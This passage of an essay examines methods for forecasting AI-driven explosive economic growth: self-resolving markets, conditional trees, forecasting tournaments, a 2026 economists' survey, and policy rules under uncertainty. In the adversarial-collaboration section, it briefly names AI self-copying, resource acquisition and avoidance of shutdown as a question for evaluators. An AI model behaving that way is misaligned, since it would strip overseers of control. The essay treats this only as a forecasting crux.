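But people can also settle on answers other than the truth. Karger and his co-authors imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three answers match. Each can write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these can be a stable shared answer, because anyone who departs from it loses the prize. If Anna always does the serious work, and the others know that somebody will, the group can win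 only by answering 500 million. This also requires everyone who does the work to expect other careful people to reach the same answer.

That last condition fails for explosive growth. If an AI researcher puts the chance at 25 percent but expects a team of superforecasters to say 2.5 percent, she will earn the most by writing 2.5 percent, and the organiser will never learn what she thinks.

The paper discusses this problem, where a forecaster expects the other team to be biased, along with laziness, collusion and private information. It proposes recruiting people with good records so that nobody expects bias, and using large teams to deal with private information. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Large teams help with facts that people can look up, but not with a judgement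 that one side has heard and rejected.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 volunteers, who answered ten questions about 30 June 2021, such as the temperature in Central Park and the number of new Covid cases in India. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100 each. In a second group, the winners would be those whose answers came closest to a superforecaster panel's. Members of a third group had an equal chance of winning regardless of their answers. The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the third group's average.

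| How volunteers could win | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Being close to the actual outcome | −0.53 |
| Being close to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| By lot | −0.34 |

On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the volunteers rewarded for predicting the outcome did slightly better than those rewarded for predicting the superforecasters' estimates. Both groups clearly did better than volunteers with no incentive. But the forecasts looked less than four weeks ahead, and superforecasters have a good record on questions like these, so predicting their estimates was almost the same task as predicting the weather. Nobody knows whether predicting superforecasters' estimates of growth in 2080 would be as close to predicting growth itself.

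A second study shows how the method can go wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated American Covid deaths, first as things stood and then under each of 13 policies. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies in nearly the same order (the rank correlation was 0.83). Both teams' forecasts of deaths were far too low, however. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast 110,000, and 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

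Their ranking of the policies may still have been good, because it depends on differences between forecasts, and a shared error could cancel out. Later research supported some of the ranking. However, several later studies found only weak evidence for both teams' favourite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order, perhaps because most real orders were looser than the one in the question. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

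Karger and his co-authors also warn that a conditional forecast can reflect the causes of the condition as well as its effects. Governments impose mask mandates when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still forecast more deaths with a mandate than without one. Similarly, a forecast of growth "if AGI arrives by 2035" also reflects the effects of whatever brought AGI about, such as an enormous investment boom. Karger and his co-authors avoided this problem by asking people to imagine that the policy began at once with everything else unchanged. That is much harder to imagine for AGI than for a mask mandate.

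### Markets that pay on the last forecast

In an ordinary prediction market, people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that needs no event:

1. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability.
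3. When it closes, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome.
4. The organiser pays each person according to how far they moved the forecast toward the last one. The final few people get a flat fee instead.

If the previous forecast was p, yours is q and the last is r, your payment is r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), multiplied by a stake. If the stake is $100 and you move the forecast from 10 to 20 percent, you win about $8.50 if the last person says 25 percent and lose about $7.70 if the last person says 5 percent. Someone who repeats the previous forecast gets nothing, which removes one of the temptations in the story of Anna, Bob and Charlie.

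Without the flat fee, people who forecast just before the end could profit by misleading the last person. Earlier forecasters have less influence because many others add what they know afterward. The number of later forecasters needed to limit that influence depends on how much each of them knows. If everyone's private evidence is 1.5 times as probable under one outcome as under the other, the paper's formula guarantees that, with about 150 later forecasters, the final forecast you expect is within one percentage point of your own belief. If the evidence is only 1.04 times as probable, it takes about 3,500. Most evidence about growth late in the century is about that weak, since even a decade of ordinary growth is only about 1.03 times as probable under one outcome as under the other.

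The proof that people will report honestly also assumes that everyone starts from the same prior and has evidence that is independent given the true answer. Clancy thinks people disagree about explosive growth because they start from different priors, and most of them have read the same few models. In such a market, economists and AI researchers would do best to guess which camp the last person will come from.

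Some evidence suggests that ordinary people would not behave so strategically. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* compared the two kinds of market in a laboratory and found that people could trade in much the same way in both, apparently taking the question at face value. But this was one experiment, whose participants had less reason to manipulate the price than a company whose valuation depends on expectations of fast growth. If 10 of 100 traders conspire, they have roughly a 10 percent chance of supplying the last forecast. Manipulators in an ordinary market eventually lose when the question resolves, but in a self-resolving market only the other traders can make them lose. Prices can be slow to recover from manipulation even in ordinary markets. When researchers placed random trades in 817 markets on the platform Manifold, they could still see the effect on prices 60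 days later.

### Nearer questions that bear on the distant one

Another approach still relies on real outcomes, but asks about nearer events that bear on the distant one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that organisers should measure how informative a question is, as well as how accurate the answers are. The Forecasting Research Institute later developed a method called conditional trees, in which interviewers ask an expert which events in the next few years would most change their view of a distant outcome, and how likely that outcome would be if each event did or did not happen.

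Suppose the near question is whether American productivity growth will average more than 4 percent a year from 2027 to 2031. Today's estimates are the two medians from the 2022 tournament, and the other probabilities are invented.

| | Higher forecaster | Lower forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of explosive growth by 2100, today | 25% | 2.5% |
| Chance that productivity passes the mark | 20% | 5% |
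| Chance of explosive growth if it does | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of explosive growth if it does not | 16% | 2.1% |

One measure of the question's value is how much its answer should reduce a forecaster's expected Brier score on the distant event. For the forecaster with the higher estimate, the expected score falls from 0.188 to 0.157, about 16 percent. For the one with the lower estimate, it falls by about 1 percent, because that person thinks the surprising answer is unlikely and would not change the forecast much if it came.

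The answer would also test the two forecasters directly. A productivity boom would favour the one who gave it a 20 percent chance over the one who gave it 5 percent, by 4 to 1. But their estimates of explosive growth would then be 60 and 10 percent, further apart in percentage points than they are now, so a question can be very informative without settling a dispute.

The institute tried the method on a different distant outcome, human extinction caused by AI before 2100. Interviews with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Other superforecasters then judged how much they would learn from the answers. On average, the questions due to resolve by 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from existing forecasting sites.

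This result is encouraging, but the judges measured informativeness by their own expectations. If they were wrong about how productivity growth relates to explosive growth, or how a model's test scores relate to extinction, the near-term question would have a clear answer and everyone would still change their forecasts in the wrong direction. People may also fail to change their minds as they said they would, but writing the numbers down first makes this obvious. Most published arguments about growth don't allow that check.

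### Moll's bet

Ben Moll has bet that American growth per head will stay under 15 percent in every year through 2033. If he is right, the bet will resolve in early 2034, when statisticians publish the last figures. He could lose sooner if growth reaches 15 percent in an earlier year. A public bet makes both sides agree on a rule beforehand and gives them a reason not to exaggerate.

If Moll wins, that will count heavily against anyone who expected growth of 30 percent within the decade, but it will be almost no evidence about the distant case. His winning would favour the tournament's superforecasters over its AI experts by only about 1.02 to 1, using the same calculation as for a quiet decade and treating American growth as equivalent to the world's.

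Moll would also collect the same winnings whether growth turned out to be 2 percent or 12 percent a year, even though 12 percent would be the biggest economic event in generations and would embarrass him.

If he loses, people will have to find out why, because very fast growth can have causes other than AI. American output per head grew by more than 15 percent a year from 1941 to 1943 because the country was mobilising for war. Even if AI were plainly the cause, the result would show that very fast growth is possible, but not whether it will last, what it will do to wages, or who will own the machines.

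The odds people accept are imperfect evidence of their beliefs too. As with bonds, a bet on explosive growth pays out when the winner is already much richer and needs the money less. Long bets also tie money up. Suppose a market makes traders put up the full stake and pays no interest on it, while government bonds pay 4 percent. A person who is 97.5 percent sure that growth will stay under 15 percent should pay no more than 71 cents today for a contract worth $1 in eight years. A person who gives explosive growth a 25 percent chance should pay no more than 18 cents for the opposite contract. Any price for the second contract between 18 and 29 cents would attract neither of them, so the price could stay in that range for years without reflecting what either of them believes. An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest, and two people who trust each other can avoid it by paying only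 when the bet ends.

### The 2022 tournament and what followed

The Forecasting Research Institute used several of these ideas in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in teams that mixed the two. Finally, they read another team's arguments. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, for good written reasoning, and for predicting other participants' answers to long-range questions.

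Over months of argument, the superforecasters' median probability of growth above 15 percent fell from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' stayed at 25 percent. The gap between them therefore grew from 20 percentage points to 22.5. In terms of odds, the gap doubled, with the experts' odds going from about 6 times the superforecasters' to 13 times.

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who share a prior, and who each know exactly what the other believes, cannot keep disagreeing. Srinivasan and colleagues build their market on this result. The forecasters who stuck to their positions must have failed to meet at least one of these conditions. They may have started from different priors or thought that the other side reasoned badly. Some may not have tried very hard, since a prize for persuading people about 2100 is a weak incentive.

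The institute tested that last possibility in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to spend eight weeks on the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. The two sides also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the gap. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would report that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty.

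The sceptics and the worried group were closer on long-term risk. For severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or wellbeing, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. Disagreement about growth may be similar, since Moll and Imas reject double-digit growth by the late 2030s but decline to argue about 2100. This is only an analogy, because none of the 22 participants were working on growth.

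By 2025 enough of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved for the institute to check whether the more accurate forecasters held different long-run views. It found no clear relation between a person's accuracy on these questions and how much long-run risk they saw. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind effectively did so in July 2025, which gives a likelihood ratio of almost 4 to 1 in the experts' favour.

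This does not show that all the long-run views are equally good. Each person had answered only a limited number of questions, many of them related, so luck could hide a modest link between accuracy and long-run views. Skill may also be narrow. In Tetlock's 25-year study, specialists were better than generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but no better at forecasting border changes. Accuracy in predicting test scores for 2025 may be weak evidence of how well a person can judge an economy's response to superintelligence.

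### Growth forecasts from 560 people

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues, is the largest attempt to separate those two judgements. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public completed a questionnaire that took eight hours on average. They gave probabilities for three scenarios describing what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people can today. The scenarios did not specify how widely firms would use AI, so participants had to judge that themselves.

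- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can review research literature as well as a good doctoral student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Economists gave this scenario a 39 percent chance and forecast growth of 2.0 percent a year up to 2030 if it happened.
- **Moderate:** AI can do nearly all five-day programming jobs, robotaxis can drive anywhere people can, and partly autonomous laboratories make rapid advances. Economists gave it 47 percent and forecast growth of 2.6 percent.
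- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most tasks and can compress years of research into months or days. Economists gave it 14 percent and forecast growth of 3.3 percent.

The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly US GDP growth, first with their own beliefs about AI and then assuming the rapid scenario happens.

| | 2025–2029, own beliefs | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, own beliefs | 2045–2049, rapid |
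|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

People quote two correct figures for growth in the rapid scenario, 3.5 percent and about 4 percent. The first is the economists' median forecast for 2045 to 2049, given in both the full paper and the summary that Karger and colleagues wrote for the institute's website. The second is in the abstract of both the Chicago Federal Reserve and National Bureau of Economic Research versions, where "around 4%" refers to "experts", a word the paper also uses for economists, AI specialists and superforecasters together. The economists' forecasts varied widely, from 1 percent at the 10th percentile to 7 percent at the 90th.

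The economists' forecasts for income and ownership also changed moderately. In the rapid scenario, they expected labour's share of output to fall from about 55 percent now to 45 percent in 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of wealth, up from 71 percent. They still expected median household income to rise, from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050 after inflation. Trammell and Patel expect labour's share to fall toward zero, but only after machines can do everything, which the rapid scenario does not assume.

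### What the forecasters disagree about

Karger and colleagues then measured how much of the uncertainty about growth came from disagreement, and over what. For growth up to 2030, they divided the total variance in the economists' forecasts into four parts:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
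| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economy accounts for about fifty times as much variance as disagreement about the pace of AI. The proportions for 2050 are similar. This is the evidence behind their disagreement with Cunningham.

The result depends on the range of growth rates the economists were willing to consider. Suppose two of them agree that growth will be 2 percent normally and 4 percent in the rapid scenario, but one gives that scenario a 5 percent chance and the other 25 percent. Their overall forecasts will be 2.1 and 2.5 percent. If they had instead agreed on 20 percent growth in the rapid scenario, their forecasts would have been 2.9 and 6.5 percent. Disagreement about AI's pace therefore looks unimportant when everyone thinks a fast pace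 would make little difference, but it could account for most of the dispute among people who expect explosive growth after full automation.

The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030. If one economist expects progress to stall after that and another expects superintelligence by 2040, they may forecast very different growth for the late 2040s in the same scenario. The calculation would count this as disagreement about economics, though it is about AI. It also leaves out the most extreme views, because Karger and his co-authors capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the forecasts, and some AI specialists had forecast much higher growth.

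They acknowledge part of this. The scenarios combine office work with robotics, so two people who choose the same one may picture different machines, although the written explanations suggest that most pictured similar ones. They also had to drop between 11 and 21 percent of economists' answers, depending on the question, because the probabilities were inconsistent. Results from a later panel, surveyed in February 2026, support their conclusion. Its members thought the rapid scenario was more likely than the first group did, but their economic forecasts were similar.

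### Is agreement evidence?

For 2025 to 2029, the median growth forecast of every group in the survey was either 2.4 or 2.5 percent. This agreement may not confirm the economists' forecasts, since the public gave almost the same answer without any training in economics. Karger and his co-authors suggest that the answers may be similar because the survey prominently displayed past growth, which was around 2 percent, and forecasters stayed too close to it.

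Agreement is evidence for a claim only if people would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Economists who learned from the same data and textbooks would probably forecast growth of 3 or 4 percent whether or not machines were about to transform the economy, so their agreement is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The Covid tournament shows that even careful forecasters who never speak to one another can agree in this uninformative way.

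Adding more forecasters helps little if they tend to make the same errors. If their errors are independent, the average of 69 forecasts is much more accurate than a single forecast. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 69 is only about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasts, and averaging 401 is hardly any better. The correlation among economists' errors in forecasting growth after full automation is unknown, but it could easily be that high.

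The AI experts' 25 percent median is also weaker evidence than the same median from as many independent forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about advanced AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. People who learned to think about AI from the same friends and essays may share the same mistakes.

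Agreement should count for more when it comes from groups that think differently. Economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public all expect faster AI progress to mean faster growth, fewer people in the labour force and more concentrated wealth. That is some evidence about the direction of each change, but hardly any about its size. The organisers of a future survey could test how much of the agreement on size comes from seeing the historical chart by showing it to only a random half of the participants.

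## How much weight should a decision give to such forecasts?

Governments have to decide whether to retrain workers, change taxes or build new welfare systems long before forecasters agree about growth after full automation. Many of these decisions depend only on whether the chance of a loss is above some level, and two people with very different estimates can agree that it is.

### A measure that costs 10

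Suppose a program to pay and retrain people who lose their jobs to machines costs $10 billion and prevents a loss of $200 billion if rapid economic change comes. If the chance of rapid change is p, the program prevents an average loss of $200 billion × p, so it is worth its cost when p is above 10/200, or 5 percent.

| Chance of rapid change | Average loss prevented | Average gain after paying 10 |
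|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | −6 |
| 14% | 28 | +18 |
| 40% | 80 | +70 |

Someone who forecasts 14 percent and someone who forecasts 40 percent should both want the measure, so they gain nothing for this decision by arguing over the difference. Either of them does have reason to argue with someone who forecasts 2 percent, because that disagreement could affect the decision.

The 14 percent is the chance that the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave to rapid AI progress by 2030. It measures how likely AI is to have certain abilities, not how likely it is that an economy with superintelligence will exist or that anyone will lose 200. To estimate the chance of the loss, the official would multiply 14 percent by the chance that such progress would cause it. The product is above 5 percent only if that second chance is above 36 percent. Few of the economists would presumably go that high,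 since they expected only modestly faster growth in the rapid scenario. But the loss could also come after 2030 or with slower AI progress, and both possibilities add to the total.

The 5 percent threshold also assumes that the measure works perfectly. If retraining prevents only half the loss, the threshold rises to 10 percent. Studies of past retraining programmes can narrow the estimate of how much loss retraining prevents, but more argument about the economy of 2040 probably can't.

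### Waiting for the data

The simplest policy is to do nothing until rapid change shows up in the statistics. The best argument for it is that people have often wrongly expected machines to end work. In 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling told President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income, and asked for a guaranteed income for everyone. American unemployment was about 5 percent that year and fell below 4 percent by 1966. By waiting two years, the government avoided paying for a response to a crisis that didn't happen.

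The case for waiting depends partly on whether the data arrive in time for the measure to help. Suppose the government pays its 10 only after it sees the change, when the measure can prevent only part of the loss of 200. Acting now costs 10 whether or not the change happens. Waiting costs nothing unless the change happens, in which case it costs 10 plus the part of the loss that the late measure fails to prevent. If the chance of the change is 14 percent, waiting is cheaper on average if the late measure prevents more than about 70 percent of the loss. At 40 percent, it would have to prevent more than about 92 percent. At 2 percent, waiting is cheaper even if the late measure prevents nothing.

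It would take about six years of productivity growth like that of 2025 to be reasonably sure that the trend had risen, but in Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario wages collapse after about three. John Williams, who runs the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, counted understanding structural change as it happens among the most fundamental challenges economic policymakers face (*Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, 2026). Recognizing a change late could lead the Fed to set the wrong interest rates. The Taylor rule, for example, sets rates from inflation and the gap between actual output and the output the economy can sustain. If sustainable growth rises from 2 to 3 percent a year and the Fed takes three years to notice, it will think output is 3 percent too high when it is exactly right. The original version of the rule would then make interest rates 1.5 percentage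 points too high, though a rise in the neutral interest rate would offset part of that error.

The opposite mistake may have been worse. Williams says the productivity slowdown of the 1970s contributed to stagflation, the decade's combination of high inflation and high unemployment, though he warns that many other influences make its effect hard to isolate. The economist Athanasios Orphanides later argued that the Fed had kept interest rates too low for years because it overestimated how much the economy could produce.

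People who plan to wait also have to choose which data to watch. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of which jobs are exposed to AI. Two use records of chatbot use, and the other three use expert judgement, ChatGPT's own ratings and job advertisements. The measures disagree most about the jobs most often called at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation, according to *We are driving in the fog*, an article in Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026). A government that promised to act when "exposed" jobs started to disappear could find that they were disappearing by one measure and growing by another.

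Waiting for evidence suits some decisions better than others. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to adjust workforce policy in response to observed effects such as job losses, but to base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do. The workforce advice is sensible if a retraining scheme can start quickly, but if the scheme takes three years to set up, the jobs it trains people for may be gone by the time it opens.

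### Averaging over models

A government that doesn't want to wait can give each model or expert view a weight and choose the policy with the best weighted average result. Nobody then has to decide which view is right. A view that is probably wrong can still affect the decision if its consequences would be serious enough, and critics can dispute the weights because they are written down.

Suppose an official gives 80 percent weight to a 2 percent chance of rapid change, 15 percent weight to a 14 percent chance, and 5 percent weight to a 40 percent chance. The weighted average is 1.6 + 2.1 + 2.0 = 5.7 percent, which is high enough to justify the measure. If the official moves 3 points of weight from the highest estimate to the lowest, the average falls to about 4.6 percent, which is too low to justify it.

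No available evidence can justify weights that precise. A quiet decade would only cut a 5 percent weight on the AI experts' view to about 4.9 percent. Counting models doesn't justify them either, because many models share assumptions. But if the official can't tell whether the chance is above or below break-even, the decision makes little difference on average. The measure gains 1.4 on average at 5.7 percent and loses about 0.9 at 4.6 percent.

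A decision should be based on each policy's average result across the forecasts, not on the average forecast. If growth has a 90 percent chance of being 2 percent and a 10 percent chance of being 18 percent, the average is 3.6 percent, which neither forecast predicts. A pension system designed for 3.6 percent growth would promise too much if growth were 2 percent. If growth were 18 percent, it would do little to help workers whose wages had collapsed.

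### Planning without probabilities

Alex Imas argued for scenarios over dated forecasts in a June 2026 discussion with Trammell and Patel. When a forecast misses its date, people tend to discard its claim about what would happen as well. Dates in this field are unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date AI researchers gave for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between two successive surveys. A plan built around the earlier date would have needed rewriting within about a year, but the change would not have affected an analysis of what full automation does to wages.

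Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of AGI to build scenarios and not as point estimates. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and the review argues that governments should treat AI in the same way, choosing futures that are plausible, would matter a great deal and lack adequate preparation. It also makes a good point about why officials ignore probabilities. A 20 percent chance of some event tells them little unless they also know whether their decision would change it. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose under the researchers' direction, and it summarises published work, so it is a better guide to what forecasters think than independent support for it.)

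The best-known success of scenario planning comes from the oil company Shell, whose planners described a sudden rise in oil prices before the one in 1973. Managers who had considered this possibility reportedly adapted faster than their rivals. But this is one remembered success, and nobody keeps a list of the scenarios that companies prepared for and never needed.

The main weakness of using scenarios without probabilities is that a planner with a limited budget can't prepare for everything, and so has to treat words like "plausible" as probabilities. Moll and Imas say they are not forecasting, but they also call double-digit growth extremely unlikely in the near term, which gives a finance minister reason not to spend much preparing for it. A planner who refuses to rank three scenarios and divides the money equally is in effect giving them equal weight.

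Detailed scenarios also seem more likely than they are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, because the first question already covered a break that followed an invasion. The detail in Citrini's memo from 2028 likewise made it more convincing than a plain statement that AI might cause a recession.

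### Policies that do tolerably in every case

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed a more systematic method, now called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Their main example was economic development and the environment over the twenty-first century. (Steven Popper is not the philosopher who attacked Marx.) In outline, analysts:

1. list the policies they could choose;
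2. use a computer to test each one under a very large number of combinations of assumptions;
3. work out each policy's regret in each case, meaning how much worse it does than the best policy for that case;
4. look for the conditions in which a promising policy does badly, change it to cope with them, and run the tests again.

The changes in step 4 often make a policy adaptive, so that it starts small and grows if certain signs appear. Suppose the government splits the measure that costs 10, spending 2 now to pass a law and test a payment system, and the other 8 only if rapid change comes. Suppose also that the late measure prevents 90 percent of the loss with this preparation and half without it. The table shows the total cost of each policy, including any loss it fails to prevent.

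| | No rapid change | Rapid change | Average at 2% | Average at 14% | Average at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 200 | 4.0 | 28.0 | 80.0 |
| Wait, then pay 10 | 0 | 110 | 2.2 | 15.4 | 44.0 |
| Prepare for 2, then pay 8 | 2 | 30 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| Pay 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Preparing is the cheapest policy for any chance between about 2.4 and 29 percent. Outside that range it costs only slightly more than the best policy, with a difference of 0.4 from waiting at a 2 percent chance and 3.2 from paying now at 40 percent. Waiting, by contrast, costs 34 more than paying now at 40 percent. An official who believes only that the chance is somewhere between 2 and 40 percent therefore has a good reason to prepare, even if forecasters disagree.

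The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much preparation helps. If a late measure prevented 50 percent of the loss without preparation and only 60 percent with it, preparing would never be the cheapest policy, whatever the chance of rapid change. An analyst would do better to study how much preparation helps than whether rapid change has a 10 or a 20 percent chance.

Preparation can cost even less than this. Trammell suggests a basic income that would grow only if capital's share of income passed 80 percent, so it would cost nothing until then. But even in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, capital owners receive 55 percent of income in 2030, so such a law would have no effect. A legislature worried about that scenario would need a lower trigger and have to accept more false alarms.

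The weakness of robust decision making is that someone has to choose which futures to test. A policy can do well in a million simulated cases and fail in one that nobody included, just as Tetlock's 1988 list of possible nuclear powers left out Ukraine. Including very unlikely futures also causes trouble for analysts who use no probabilities and pick the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Here that policy is to pay 10 now. Its worst regret is 10, if the change never comes, while the worst for preparing is 20, if it does. These analysts would make the same choice even if the chance of the change were one in a million, because the calculation doesn't include that chance. They can avoid this by asking how likely the bad futures would have to be to change their choice, which is how the range of 2.4 to 29 percent was calculated.

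### Tiny chances of huge losses

Ordinary averaging goes wrong in a similar way when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose someone says the loss would be 200 million instead of 200. The measure that costs 10 would then be worth taking if the chance of that loss were above one in 20 million. Nobody can show that the chance of a wage collapse, or almost anything else, is lower than that, so averaging would favor whoever describes the worst disaster.

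Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an astronomical reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can always raise the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

Economists met the same difficulty over climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman showed that if the probability of disasters falls too slowly as their severity rises, the average loss has no limit, and society should then be willing to give up almost everything to reduce the risk. William Nordhaus replied that this result depends on an odd assumption, that people would pay almost any price to avoid even a minute chance of being left with nothing. Everyday behavior suggests they would not, since people accept a small risk of death when they drive to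 the shops.

If a decision rule ignores every chance below some level, its results depend on how people divide up the risks. A government that ignores a thousand independent risks of 0.1 percent each has a 63 percent chance of suffering at least one. It is better to look for tiny chances that favor the opposite choice. A heavy tax on computing power might prevent a collapse in wages, but it might also delay the drug that would have stopped the next pandemic. If nobody has any evidence about which of these one-in-a-million chances is larger, they give no reason to act in either direction, and the decision should depend on chances that people have some grounds for estimating.

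The forecast probabilities of explosive growth are large enough to affect a decision. The superforecasters gave it a 2.5 percent chance, or one in forty, and householders insure against fires that are far less likely. That probability would justify a measure that costs less than a fortieth of the loss it prevents, provided that explosive growth would cause the loss.

### What institutions do now

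The Federal Reserve treats interest rates and long-range planning differently. In his August speech at Jackson Hole, *In Our Time*, Fed chairman Kevin Warsh (2026) said that recommendations from the Fed's task force on productivity and jobs would have "no bearing" on its current decisions. He warned against setting policy on stale data or isolated figures, and said that in July he and most of his colleagues had preferred to wait for new information. Waiting usually does little harm because the Fed can change interest rates at its next meeting a few weeks later, although Williams's examples show that a mistake about the productivity trend can last for years.

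For the longer run the Fed uses scenarios. Warsh opened the task force's conference in San Francisco on 16 November with the speech that the Fed published as *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026). His term for AI there was "super intelligence". AP explains that an executive order from President Trump requires federal agencies to use it for AI in general, so Warsh was not discussing only machines that far exceed people. The Fed's staff had used models to work out three outcomes, which EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026) describes:

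- AI raises productivity, workers and owners both gain, growth stays above its long-run average and the country remains close to full employment.
- Growth is faster, but widespread automation replaces some jobs and unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment.
- AI disappoints after heavy investment, share prices fall and unemployment rises more. The economy eventually recovers, without the productivity gains.

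Warsh said that the three scenarios were illustrative, not forecasts, and that the most accurate scenario might not be among them. The warning is useful because none of the three describes an economy in which machines do nearly all the work. They cover investment and employment over the next few years, which is what a central bank mostly needs, so the name "super intelligence" doesn't show that the Fed has studied that more distant case.

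The Cato Institute favours tying the Fed to fixed rules. Its article *Marc Andreessen's Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* argues that credible estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ about tenfold, and that the Fed would be unwise to pick one and set policy around it. It adds that earlier in 2026 the Fed saw no chance that it would raise interest rates that year, but by November it was about to do so for the second time. Warsh seems to agree about the uncertainty, since the article quotes him as saying, "We can't know the future and ought not to pretend otherwise." But some rules still need a forecast. The Taylor rule, for example, needs an estimate of what the economy can sustain, which AI has made uncertain.

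Even if a growth forecast were certain, it would not settle what the Fed should do, because officials who accepted it could still vote differently. Warsh has argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without more inflation, which would allow lower interest rates. According to AP, Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said that permanently faster productivity growth could raise rates even if inflation fell, because firms would want to borrow more to invest. Many other Fed officials think that data centre construction is pushing prices up now.

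The people advising the Fed also have a stake in the answer. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* page (2026) lists the task force's three leaders as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Charles Jones of Stanford, who is on leave at Anthropic, and Asha Sharma of Microsoft. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions that make forecasts be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The leaders' claims haven't been uniformly grand. Andreessen told the conference that AI's economic effects would disappoint "utopians" and "doomers" alike, and Jones's best-known work on the subject is about bottlenecks. Still, investors and AI companies are natural people to ask what firms are doing now, but they are less obviously the right judges of what it will lead to.

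Economists outside government have been blunter. On 13 July 2026 more than 200 of them, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, published a statement called "We Must Act Now". According to Lichtenberg, they say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, with large-scale job losses or great gains in living standards. They conclude that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics of such AI and build incentives and institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

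Korinek, one of the organisers, compared the situation to driving in fog. Acemoglu also signed, although his estimates and Korinek's are near opposite ends of the published range. This is good evidence that people can agree to prepare while disagreeing about growth, but weaker evidence that any particular kind of preparation is worth its cost. The statement gives no probabilities, names no measure with a price and says only that AI "may" and "could" do these things, so someone who thought the chance was 1 percent could sign it. Studying the question costs little enough to be worthwhile at almost any probability. Steering AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them could be very expensive, and the signatories may disagree about that as soon as someone proposes a tax.

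### A procedure for one claim

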